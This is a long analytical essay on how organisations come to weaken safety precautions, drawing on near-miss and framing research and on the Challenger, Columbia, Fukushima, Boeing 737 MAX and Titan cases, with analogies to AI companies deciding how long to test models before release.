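After Challenger, NASA reorganised the programme and created a new safety office. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that by 2003, schedule pressure, a silent safety programme and too little concern about unexpected results had all returned. NASA later tried again by creating a technical authority independent of the programme's managers.

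### Why a lucky escape looks like a success

Experiments can show how people usually respond to a near miss, while two accidents cannot. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley ran several for *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In the first, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors read about the manager of a space project and rated the manager's performance. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one whose mission failed.

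Dillon and Tinsley then found that participants who learned of earlier near misses were more willing to choose a risky option, such as driving a Mars rover on through weather that could damage it. They felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If managers in companies respond the same way, they may act as though a risk has fallen even when a report gives them an accurate figure. However, these were exercises on paper with nobody's life at stake, and a company has reviewers who might correct one person's mistake.

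A safe outcome justifies some extra confidence, but it may not justify much. Suppose that each Shuttle flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row would then be 0.96^24, or about 38%, so a record like NASA's before Challenger is compatible with a risk that few people would accept. The same arithmetic applies to an AI company that releases models in stages and learns from how people use them, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The company will soon find common problems, but a year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence against a risk of one every ten years.

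### Why prevention gets no credit

Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, management researchers at MIT, explain why organisations keep cutting preventive work even when it pays off. Their article *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001) draws on case studies of companies that tried to improve how they worked. In their model, output depends on the hours people spend on production and on their capability, or how much they get done in an hour. Capability declines unless people also spend time on maintenance, training and improvement.

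As an illustration, suppose a team works 40 hours a week and spends 8 of them on maintenance. At a capability of 1 unit an hour, it produces 32 units a week. If it drops the maintenance, output immediately rises to 40, but capability then falls by 5% a month. Weekly output is 38 units in the second month, about 33 in the fifth, and 31 in the sixth, which is below where the team started. A manager who looks at the results after a month or two will think the cut was a success.

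A team in that position has fallen behind, so its managers press for more hours of production, which leaves even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. Getting out is unpleasant because output falls as soon as the team resumes maintenance and recovers only later. Managers may also see output jump when they first press for more hours and wrongly conclude that staff had been slacking and that pressure works.

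Repenning and Sterman mostly studied production and product development, where neglect eventually shows up as breakdowns and defects. Neglect of precautions against rare disasters may never show. An AI company that stops testing for a one-in-a-hundred danger gets its releases out sooner, and in 99 cases out of 100 nothing happens to suggest this was a mistake. The staff who used to run the test also can't point to a disaster they prevented.

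### What could have been checked at the time

An accident makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, describes the Rogers Commission's verdict as a failure to prevent "a predictable accident". Yet most anomalies that engineers accept never cause a disaster. In test firings of the Titan, an older rocket with similar seals, hot gas routinely reached the O-rings through a gap in the putty. Over a thousand Titan joints had still flown without a failure. The engineer who reminded NASA of this in 1984 thought the Shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than the Titan's. But NASA could never have flown if it had stopped for every anomaly, so accepting one is by itself weak evidence that its standards had slipped.

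NASA's reasons for accepting the damage are stronger evidence, and a reviewer could have checked them before either accident. One sign of slipping standards is that people stay confident in a limit after a result exceeds it. By July 1985 Thiokol had lowered its estimate of the maximum possible damage to 0.070 inches. The Rogers Commission found that the headquarters review that month covered the O-ring that had lost 0.171 inches, but not the fact that this was more than twice the estimate.

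A reviewer could also have checked whether the safeguards the argument relied on still existed. In February 1985 headquarters accepted leaks past the first ring partly because there was a second one, although NASA had officially stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup in December 1982. The analysis behind headquarters' 1985 decision had shrunk from 18 pages to one on its way up, and the one-page version left out the effect of cold.

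NASA staff also closed problems they had not solved. The first known loss of foam from the part of the tank involved in the Columbia accident came in 1983. Staff closed the anomaly because they had repaired the tiles, but the review documents did not address why the foam had come off. Five days before Challenger's launch, NASA's tracking system listed the O-ring problem as closed while engineers were still working on a fix. Mulloy called the entry an error, but Thiokol had requested the closure. The engineer who drafted the request told the Rogers Commission that he did it because he was asked to.

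A reviewer could look for the same things at an AI company. If a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company then raises the threshold, the reviewer can ask what new evidence justified the change and whether that evidence existed before the model exceeded the old threshold. If the company relies on a monitoring system to justify a shorter test, the reviewer can check that the system is running.

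These signs come from two disasters, so they cannot show how many organisations do the same things without an accident. Some would be false alarms. A reviewer who finds one of these signs can start by asking for the missing evidence and does not have to stop the launch straight away. Sometimes that evidence will show that the looser limit is fine.

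## Describing a precaution as an obstacle, and when the description is true

According to premise 4, people judge a request for more evidence before a launch differently depending on whether it is described as ordinary care or as an obstacle. Researchers have tested the effect of wording many times, mostly on students and voters rather than on company executives. Whatever effect the word has, it is fair to call a test an obstacle if it delays a useful product and prevents almost no harm.

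### Two kinds of frame

The communication scholar Robert Entman writes in *Framing* (1993) that a frame makes some aspects of an issue prominent and so promotes a view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge those involved and what to do about it. A frame does not have to do all four, and what it leaves out can matter as much as what it includes.

Suppose an AI company is considering a four-week delay to test a new model. Applying Entman's four functions gives two quite different accounts of the delay.

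| | Obstacle frame | Protective frame |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Customers wait four weeks for a better model | Nobody knows yet whether the model helps people make weapons |
| Cause | The safety team's schedule | A new model with abilities that are hard to predict |
| Judgement | The company is timid | The company is responsible |
| Remedy | Launch now and fix problems as they appear | Finish the tests, then decide |

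The facts in both columns can be true at the same time. The columns differ in which facts they include, which researchers call emphasis framing. In equivalency framing, two descriptions state the same fact in different ways, such as "customers will lose four weeks of the coming year" and "customers will have the model for 48 of the next 52 weeks."

It is inconsistent to change one's mind between two equivalent descriptions, but someone who does so after hearing about the weapons tests may have learned something relevant. This makes emphasis framing hard to separate from ordinary argument, and most talk of precautions as obstacles is emphasis framing.

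A frame can also narrow the options people consider. In Entman's example, US news coverage before the 1991 Gulf War presented a choice between war now and sanctions now with war probably later, and rarely mentioned negotiation. A team that has to choose between launching a model today and launching it in four weeks may similarly never discuss releasing it to a few hundred customers first.

Vocabulary can have the same effect. Entman cites the sociologist William Gamson's observation that once people widely accept a term, anyone who uses a different one risks losing credibility. If everybody at a company calls the test period "the delay", a researcher who calls it something else may sound out of touch.

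### How speakers present precautions as obstacles

People who present precautions as obstacles often leave out the harm the precautions prevent, ask cautious people to prove the danger, question their motives, or point to a rival who will not wait. Three prominent Americans have each done at least one of these things in public. They were talking about AI development or regulation in general, so their statements are examples of this rhetoric, but not evidence that any company shortened a test.

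Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes its claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". The manifesto calls it a form of murder when people die because AI that could have saved them was held back. The concern is serious, because patients do die waiting for cures, but the claim leaves out the deaths AI might cause. A commentary in Fortune (2023) asked about those deaths, and whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that he would have made a powerful case about the risks of slowing down if he had not gone on to list his enemies. Defenders of a precaution can make the opposite mistake by counting the people a test might save and ignoring those who have to wait.

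Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at a G20 event in September 2026 that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" rather than "hypothetical, theoretical harm" (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism*). That standard puts the burden of proof on people who worry about a new kind of accident. They have to wait for one to happen or prove that it is coming, as Thiokol's engineers had to prove the danger on the eve of the Challenger launch. Donald Trump went further that month, posting that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", which implies that there is no risk to investigate.

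European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that companies have to prove their services are safe, according to Financial Express. Taken literally, this rule could block any new model, because nobody can prove that a model will never cause harm. Requiring proof of harm instead would let through every harm that has not happened yet. When there is little evidence, the choice between these rules can settle a decision before anyone looks at the test results.

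Huang also questioned the motives of industry leaders who warn of the end of the world. The title of *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quotes what he said about them, although he added that he did not know what their motives were. He suggested that companies asking for a slowdown really want relief from existing laws. Andreessen was more careful, and said his enemies were bad ideas rather than bad people. But the list that 404 Media quotes from his manifesto includes "risk management" and "trust and safety", the usual name for the teams that handle abuse at technology companies. Employees on such a team could reasonably conclude that he meant their work.

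Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, replied that the warnings were responsible and not self-interested. A speaker's motives matter much less when others can check the claim, for example by repeating a test, than when listeners have to take the speaker's word for it. The same suspicion would apply to nearly everyone who understands frontier AI well, because they have money or a career at stake in it. That includes Huang, since Nvidia sells more chips if AI grows quickly, though Hong notes that spending on protection against rogue AI agents would also increase demand for chips.

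Trump has relied most on the threat of a rival. "Whoever wins AI, WINS," he posted in September 2026, adding that the United States was ahead of China and that he would keep it there. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that becomes more afraid of a rival's victory takes fewer precautions, unless its lead is large. The fear is sometimes justified, but whether four weeks of testing would help China depends on the size of the lead, whether testing delays the next model or only the current launch, and what China would do in the meantime. According to Financial Express, American and Chinese negotiators were discussing an AI safety notification mechanism that same month, so China may be willing to take some precautions jointly. Huang's argument does not depend on a rival. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reports him saying that the industry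 should go as fast as it can "irrespective of anyone else".

However, Huang also told CBS News that compromising safety "can't happen" and that companies should go as fast as they can, "but not faster than we should". Dina reports that he said in the same interview that the industry would never ship products before they were ready, and that weeks earlier he had advised companies to pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that he put this more strongly, saying that if laboratories insist they can't control their products, "we have to shut the labs down". In late September Nvidia released software meant to stop AI agents from exceeding their authority.

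Huang is therefore disputing predictions of extinction and the need for new laws, and has not told companies to skip tests. Under his condition, someone still has to decide when a product is ready, and by what standard. At a launch meeting, a manager who wants to release a model and a tester who wants four more weeks to test it could both quote him to support their case.

### What the experiments found

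In the best-known framing experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, participants imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths. The first programme would leave 400 people dead, while the second had a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600. Entman reports that 72% chose the first programme when the text described lives saved, but only 22% did when it described deaths.

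A delay looks like a certain loss because the company loses the four weeks whatever the tests find. Launching at once is a gamble that will probably lose nothing. Most participants who read about deaths preferred to gamble, which suggests that describing a delay as a loss could push managers towards launching.

But the gamble in the disease problem had a two-thirds chance of the worst outcome, and the dangers that justify a precaution are often much less likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) found that people often accept a small certain loss to avoid a small chance of a large one, which is one reason they buy insurance. If testers warn of a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster, describing the choice in terms of losses may make people more willing to accept a delay. The 1981 result shows that wording can greatly affect a choice, but not whether it would make a company more or less likely to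 release a model.

Emphasis frames are closer to the arguments people have about AI. Entman describes a survey by Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock (1991) in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Respondents could hold both values, and the question brought one of them to mind.

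Most of these participants read only one version. In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), the political scientist James Druckman gave people problems like the one about the disease. Some read a single version, some also read the opposite one, and others discussed the problem in small groups. The effect of the wording shrank sharply, and often disappeared, when participants read the opposite version or heard it from group members who had. Discussion reduced the effect less when everyone in the group had read the same version.

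A later and much larger review, *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), combined 138 experiments on political framing and found a similar pattern. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but these effects were small in more realistic experiments with competing frames. Effects on behaviour were negligible.

Strong existing opinions reduce the effect further. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel et al., 2015) reports a survey experiment run during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters responded to the frames by falling back on their party loyalties, whichever side the frame favored. Many people at AI companies have argued about the risks of AI for years, so a slogan about deceleration may make each side more certain of its view and convert hardly anyone.

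### Whether experts are harder to influence

In two studies, professionals were no better than students at resisting the influence of wording. Reyna, Chick and colleagues gave intelligence agents, college students and other adults 30 risky choices, worded as gains or as losses. The agents showed larger framing biases than the students and were more confident in their decisions. Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken tested hypothetical decisions about economic policy and found students and professionals about equally susceptible to framing.

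These were also one-off exercises, and the participants did not experience the outcomes of their decisions. A company that releases several models a year can learn from its decisions, at least about problems that appear soon after launch. The participants had little or no money at stake, whereas executives deciding on a launch may have a great deal. That should make the executives study the details more closely, but it also gives them a reason to welcome a description that favours launching.

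Participants also usually read a frame once, while someone in the AI industry may hear the same message every week. Entman lists repetition among the ways to make an idea more noticeable, so experiments with a single exposure could understate the frame's effect. They could also overstate it, since people get bored of slogans and learn to argue with them.

Druckman's result suggests that the effect of calling safety tests a delay depends on who attends the launch meeting. The effect should be small if a safety researcher is there to give the opposite frame by explaining what the tests are for. A meeting of managers who all read the same commentators has less protection. Wording seems very unlikely to change the decision in a clear case, such as a model that gives working instructions for a weapon, but it might when a test result is ambiguous and the meeting is evenly split. So premise 4 has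 good support for quick judgements by people who hear one side, and much weaker support for experienced teams that hear both. None of these experiments tested people who were deciding whether to release a real AI model.

### The case that precautions hold back progress

When a precaution causes a four-week delay, somebody usually loses something. Some companies deny that progress and safety conflict. Amazon, for example, said in a statement quoted by Financial Express that it does not see "a choice between progress and safety". The case against precautions has four main claims, which do not all apply to the same precautions.

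The first claim is that people lose the benefits of a technology while they wait. Germany's retreat from nuclear power is an example where researchers have estimated the loss. After the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima plant, Germany closed almost half of its reactors within months and set dates for closing the rest. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly power plant data to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. They found that coal power and imported electricity mostly replaced the lost output, and they put the cost to society at €3 to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of the study estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year. In their view, policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to consider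 the closures worthwhile.

This is a strong case, partly because so much was known. The reactors had run for decades, so researchers could estimate the danger from their record, and researchers also know a lot about what coal smoke does to people. A new AI model has no such record, and its benefits are less certain. Germany also closed its reactors permanently, whereas a test only delays a launch. Part of the lesson still applies, because people who cannot get one product will use another. If customers respond to a delay by switching to a model with weaker protections, the precaution could increase the harm it was meant to prevent.

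Critics also say that some safety measures prevent very little harm for what they cost. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995) compared published estimates for 587 measures in the United States. The median medical measure cost $19,000 for each year of life it saved, and the median measure to control toxic substances cost $2.8 million. Some measures cost more than $10 billion per year of life. The money spent on the least cost-effective measures could have saved many more people if it had been spent on others.

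These figures support replacing weak precautions with better ones rather than having fewer. They also depend on estimates of how many people a hazard kills, and no such count exists for an AI model that might help someone build a weapon. A test that has never found anything may be useless, or what it tests for may be rare, and no one can tell which from its record alone. A company could learn more by running the test on a model with a known dangerous ability. If the test misses that ability, critics have good reason to want the test dropped.

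Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has argued that developers learn things from releasing AI that they cannot learn from tests. According to Fortune (2023), his view is that nobody can determine safety in a laboratory and that public use has to influence it. Millions of users do try things that no tester thought of. Huang makes a similar point by comparing AI with cars, which became safer as the technology advanced.

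But people learned about car safety from a great many crashes, each of which killed few people and left society able to respond. The same approach works badly if the first serious incident is a catastrophe. A company can also learn a lot from a release to a small group of customers, so Altman's argument is stronger against long secret testing than against staged release. And if a company publishes a model for anyone to download, it may learn of a fault but be unable to fix the copies already in use.

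Finally, incumbents can gain from regulation. A $10 million evaluation costs a company with sales of $10 billion 0.1% of its revenue, but costs a start-up with sales of $50 million 20%. A large developer might support a costly rule that does little for safety because it hurts smaller competitors more. Suleyman answers that industries have long developed standards with governments and consumer groups, and that regulation need not slow AI down. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers or apply the strictest rules only to the most capable models, though a badly chosen threshold could still protect incumbents.

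The argument that regulation protects big companies doesn't apply to a precaution that a large company takes voluntarily and doesn't ask anyone else to adopt. Small competitors gain nothing if the company cuts its own tests, so an executive who uses this argument when discussing the company's own test schedule is misapplying it.

### How to judge a particular precaution

Whether a precaution deserves to be called an obstacle depends on how much harm it avoids, what the delay costs, whether the harm is reversible, and whether a cheaper measure would do as well. The comparison can be rough and still be useful. A precaution is worth keeping if

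reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm > cost of the precaution

The cost of a delay should include what customers and the public lose by waiting, as well as the company's lost sales. Suppose, with invented figures, that these losses total $5 million a day, so four weeks of testing cost $140 million. The tests have a 1 in 50 chance of finding a fault that would otherwise do $10 billion of damage, and the company can fix any fault it finds. On average the tests avoid $200 million of damage, which is more than they cost.

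But suppose a two-day test would find the same fault 80% of the time. It would cost $10 million and prevent $160 million of damage on average, while the remaining 26 days would cost $130 million and prevent only another $40 million. Calling the full four weeks an obstacle would then be largely accurate, though dropping the tests altogether would be a mistake.

If the damage could reach $100 billion, the last 26 days avoid $400 million in damage on average at the same cost of $130 million, so the company should keep them. The conclusion changes only because the estimate of how bad the fault could be is higher, while the test and the wording are the same.

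That estimate depends partly on whether the decision can be reversed. A company that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it soon after the first reports of trouble, which limits the damage from many faults. It cannot withdraw a published model, or take back instructions that someone has already copied. A delay is easier to undo because the company can end it on any day. Not knowing whether the damage would be $10 billion or $100 billion is a reason to wait if waiting is likely to produce better information. A four-week pause in which no one runs a useful test costs as much as one with useful tests, but avoids much less damage.

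## Companies whose own message weakened their precautions: Fukushima, the Boeing 737 MAX and the Titan submersible

None of the framing experiments involved people running a dangerous business. But after three disasters, investigators read companies' internal papers, questioned their staff, and in each case found a message that may have made a precaution harder to adopt. Japan's nuclear industry told the public that its plants were safe. Boeing promised airlines that their pilots would not need simulator training for the 737 MAX. The head of OceanGate, which took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, complained that his competitors used safety arguments to stop innovation.

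### Fukushima: when protection looks like an admission

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The plant lost nearly all its electrical power, the fuel in three reactors melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) names as a major cause the widespread assumption in Japan that its nuclear plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was unthinkable. According to IAEA slides on the report (2016), everyone involved shared this belief and reinforced it in the others.

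The industry had helped create the belief. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) describes a script for staff who dealt with the public, based on the idea that nuclear power is dangerous and so the company has to control it. But TEPCO also had a policy of not volunteering specific risks, so people heard only that the plants had many protections and were generally safe. In 2001 Japan's electricity companies tried to bring a million visitors to their nuclear plants, and employees from other departments helped receive them. After the accident, some of those employees said they regretted telling people the plants were absolutely safe.

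Meanwhile, TEPCO's estimates of the highest tsunami that could hit the plant were changing.

| Year | Estimated height | Basis | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | The tsunami from Chile in 1960, the highest on record there | Designed the plant for it |
| 2002 | 5.4–5.7 m | A method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, which assumed no source off Fukushima | Raised pumps and made buildings watertight |
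| 2008 | 15.7 m | A government panel's view that a large earthquake could occur anywhere along the offshore trench | Asked the Society to review the assumption |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | The Society's method with newer data on the seabed and tides | Raised pump motors |

The 2008 figure was close to the height the water reached in 2011. TEPCO considered a flood barrier, which would have cost tens of billions of yen (hundreds of millions of dollars), then decided the calculation was too uncertain to act on. It took no interim measures while it waited for the review, and the regulator didn't require any. The review was still going on when the tsunami came.

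TEPCO links this inaction to its public assurances. Its design staff assumed that acknowledging the need for any tsunami measure would imply that the existing plant was unsafe. They thought nearby towns and regulators would then demand excessive protection, and the reactors might have to stay shut until it was ready. TEPCO similarly feared that measures against severe accidents would make it very hard to explain why the plants were already safe enough, and would help opponents who were suing to revoke a reactor's permit. The federation of electricity companies, to which TEPCO belonged, strongly opposed legally requiring such measures.

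The promise of safety also made partial protection look useless. Staff believed the public would accept only a measure that completely contained a tsunami, so they thought about sea walls and neglected cheaper ways to limit the damage. TEPCO now thinks that waterproof battery rooms and backup power supplies might have prevented the worst of the release. In 2006 a trainee at headquarters had worked out what the plant would need at various water levels. Some of those ideas, which nobody at the company had seriously assessed, still looked useful after the accident.

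Regulation gave TEPCO little reason to question its own assurances. Ten years after the accident, a private inquiry, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, compared the system to homework that the regulator set and the company completed, with a pass counting as proof of safety. An earlier report (2012), by a commission that Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up, was harsher. It called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to flood the site could cut off all power.

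TEPCO published its reform plan two years after the accident, when it needed to regain the public's trust and critics had called its first internal report self-justifying. The plan admits to saving money, although a company in that position might prefer to confess to a mistaken belief. Managers wanted the reactors to run for as much of the year as possible, and they prioritized spending that helped achieve this. TEPCO spent tens of billions of yen dealing with cracks that could have caused a long shutdown, repairs it says did little for safety, but did not pay to waterproof the battery rooms.

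The science was also uncertain. According to the IAEA, Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, although earthquakes that large had occurred in similar places elsewhere. The 15.7 m figure came from a trial calculation that used an assumption specialists disputed. Japanese courts later acquitted former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, ruling that the executives could not have foreseen the disaster with enough certainty.

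The plant's other protections also suggest that the belief in safety does not explain everything. Its defences against earthquakes had generous margins, and the IAEA found no sign that the shaking damaged its main safety features. TEPCO also made changes after the 2002 and 2009 tsunami estimates. It could present those changes as routine because they followed a method the whole industry accepted. Acting on the 2008 estimate would have meant telling people that the sea might flood the reactor buildings. The assurances probably did the most damage where the evidence was disputed, no rule required action, and any action would have been hard to explain.

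### Boeing: a promise about pilot training

In 2011 Boeing began selling the 737 MAX, a new version of its most popular airliner, to compete with a more fuel-efficient aircraft from Airbus. One selling point was that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX after a short course on a computer. This would spare airlines simulator sessions, which are expensive and take pilots away from passenger flights. Boeing announced in 2014 that these pilots would not need a simulator course, about two years before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided what training to require.

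The best account of this promise's effects inside Boeing is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had to cut the price of each aircraft by $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft, so Boeing stood to lose $150 million on that order alone.

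The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. So Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down automatically. According to minutes of a June 2013 meeting, Boeing staff worried that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, the FAA might ask for more certification work and training. They proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a system already on the older 737, while still calling it MCAS internally. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf agreed.

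Boeing later expanded MCAS so that it could act at low speed and move the tail surface about four times as far. In March 2016, on the day managers approved this change, the chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA whether Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the change. Prosecutors accused the pilot of deceiving the agency. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept him uninformed too, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

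MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure how steeply the wing meets the air. In October 2018 a faulty reading led MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight repeatedly until it crashed into the sea off Indonesia. The pilots did not know MCAS existed. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way the following March, and the two accidents killed 346 people.

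The evidence for a link is better here than at Fukushima, because Boeing's staff wrote the contract and the minutes years before anyone died, so hindsight cannot have influenced what they wrote. The committee's staff also found that the promise affected the design. Boeing engineers proposed a system that would have cross-checked the aircraft's sensors, but managers rejected it, partly because it might have created a need for more training. In 2017 Lion Air asked about simulator training for its pilots, and Boeing employees talked the airline out of it.

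It is less clear that keeping the promise caused the crashes. A simulator course might not have included an MCAS failure, since Boeing had wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise one and respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own pilots had taken more than ten. The second crash happened even though Boeing had by then told airlines about MCAS. Designing the system to compare two sensors would probably have helped more than describing MCAS in the manual.

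The committee's staff gave several other causes, including the race with Airbus, pressure on cost and schedule, and an FAA that had delegated much of its oversight to Boeing employees. These are largely compatible with the sales promise being a cause too. Boeing made the promise because of competition from Airbus, and under the discount clause, managers would lose the company money if they broke it.

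The weaknesses in Boeing's safety culture persisted after the crashes. In February 2024, a panel of 24 experts convened by the FAA at Congress's direction reported a disconnect between what senior managers and other employees said about safety at Boeing. Many employees doubted that they could raise concerns without retaliation. Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by reorganising the unit that did certification work for the FAA, but managers could still affect the pay of the people in it. The panel studied Boeing in 2023, so its findings cannot show how staff felt when they chose a name for MCAS ten years earlier.

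### Titan: a leader who rejected safety arguments

OceanGate's submersible Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way to the Titanic, killing all five people on board, including Stockton Rush, the company's founder and chief executive. The Titan's main hull was a cylinder of carbon fibre, a material that had seldom been used at such depths. OceanGate had not submitted the submersible for classification, in which an independent body checks a vessel's design and construction against published rules.

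Rush defended that choice in terms of progress. In 2018 Rob McCallum, a specialist in deep-sea expeditions, urged him by email to have Titan classified. Rush replied that he was tired of people in the industry who used a safety argument to stop innovation and keep newcomers out of their market, according to emails the BBC published after the accident. He told Smithsonian magazine in 2019 that regulations had made commercial submersibles "obscenely safe" but had also kept the industry from innovating or growing. OceanGate told customers on its website that bringing outside inspectors up to speed on every new idea was incompatible with rapid innovation.

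Part of Rush's argument was reasonable. Rules written for steel and titanium fit carbon fibre badly, and established companies can benefit from rules that are hard for newcomers to meet. But Triton Submarines had built a submersible to reach the deepest point in the ocean and had it classified in 2019, so classification did not rule out ambitious designs. As a substitute for classification, Rush offered a system of acoustic sensors meant to detect hull damage early enough for the pilot to turn back.

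In January 2018, David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, wrote an inspection report that listed defects and asked for a scan of the hull, because he did not trust the sensors to give enough warning. OceanGate dismissed him within days. When he complained to the federal agency that protects whistleblowers, the company sued him, and he eventually dropped the complaint. In March 2018, more than 30 people from the submersible industry signed a letter warning that OceanGate's approach could end in catastrophe.

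The US Coast Guard's investigation report on the Titan (August 2025) found that OceanGate had used firings and the threat of firing to discourage staff and contractors from raising safety concerns. The company did sometimes respond to evidence of danger, and it scrapped the first hull after finding a crack in 2019. According to the report, people on board heard a loud bang in July 2022 as Titan was surfacing with its second hull, and the sensors then showed that the hull was behaving differently under pressure. OceanGate did not properly investigate, kept diving that summer, and stored the vessel outdoors through a Canadian winter. The monitoring that Rush had offered in place of outside inspection had given a warning almost a year before the implosion, but OceanGate had no independent inspector who could stop the dives.

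Rush's statements resemble the obstacle frame more closely than anything TEPCO or Boeing said, but it is harder to show that they caused anything. Rush made the decisions himself, so his words may have expressed what he already believed, and he would probably have skipped classification even if he had never talked about innovation. He believed the hull was safe enough to travel in himself. The frame could have influenced others, such as employees who accepted his explanation, customers who signed up and investors who funded the company, though the Coast Guard's evidence suggests that employees stayed quiet mainly because they feared for their jobs.

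OceanGate was also short of money by 2023, and scanning or replacing the hull would have been expensive. It operated mostly in international waters, and it called its passengers "mission specialists", which helped it avoid the rules for passenger vessels. The Coast Guard concluded that if officials had responded to Lochridge's complaint more quickly, the government might have become involved while Titan was still being tested.

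### How the message worked in each company

TEPCO, Boeing and OceanGate each produced or repeated the message themselves, and withdrawing it would have hurt them. TEPCO risked losing the consent of nearby towns and weakening its position in court, and Boeing risked losing $1 million an aircraft. At OceanGate, Rush had told customers and investors that his way of building submersibles was better than the one his critics recommended. Accepting the precaution would have meant taking back what the company had said, which gave each company another reason to resist it.

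TEPCO said that it had already taken the necessary precautions, and Boeing said that its aircraft did not need one. Neither company told the public that precautions stood in the way of progress. A reassuring message can therefore weaken a precaution as much as a message that attacks it, and it attracts less suspicion. TEPCO reports that before the accident, none of its senior nuclear managers would have denied that safety was the top priority. Its staff recited principles of safety culture at morning meetings, and its yearly reviews found no decline in that culture.

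The message could affect employees who did not believe it. Many at TEPCO apparently did, but the Boeing employees who discussed the name of MCAS knew it was a new function and changed the description because of what the FAA might do. At OceanGate, Lochridge did not believe Rush and lost his job. Better information might have changed minds at TEPCO, but it would have done much less at Boeing or OceanGate, where people already had the information and somebody with authority had a reason to ignore it.

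None of the three cases shows an outside group persuading a company to drop a precaution, whereas tobacco companies tried to persuade smokers and governments that cigarettes were harmless. The Japanese industry's joint campaign comes closest, because other companies took part, but TEPCO helped to run it. The cases therefore support premise 4, that how a precaution is described affects decisions about it, but add almost nothing to premise 5, that organised campaigns reach the people who decide.

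### Why disasters cannot show how often this happens

These three cases are well documented because people died and investigators had the legal power to demand emails and question witnesses. Researchers rarely have that power at a company where nothing has gone wrong. As with the disasters behind Rasmussen's model, this selection of cases leaves out companies that gave similar messages and had no accident.

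That omission matters a great deal if such messages are common. Suppose that 90% of companies in dangerous industries assure the public that their products are safe, and that the assurance has no effect on accidents. If we picked three companies at random from those that had a disaster, there would still be about a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that all three had given that assurance. The three companies here were chosen as well-known cases in which such a message seemed to do harm, so finding it at all three is no evidence that such messages are dangerous.

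Companies that gave similar assurances and still took precautions make a better comparison. Another Japanese nuclear company owned the Tokai plant, further down the same coast. When the local government published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007, the company began raising the wall around the plant's seawater pumps. The work was unfinished in March 2011, but the wall kept enough pumps running to cool the reactor. The industry's assurances therefore did not prevent every company from acting. But Tokai's owner had an official estimate to justify the work, and a modest wall cost much less than protection against a 15-metre wave.

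Boeing also fitted a version of MCAS to a refuelling aircraft for the US Air Force, and that version compared readings from two sensors. Boeing had not promised the Air Force that its pilots could skip simulator training. This fits the view that the sales promise weakened the design of the MAX, but the Air Force also set its own requirements, which may fully explain the difference.

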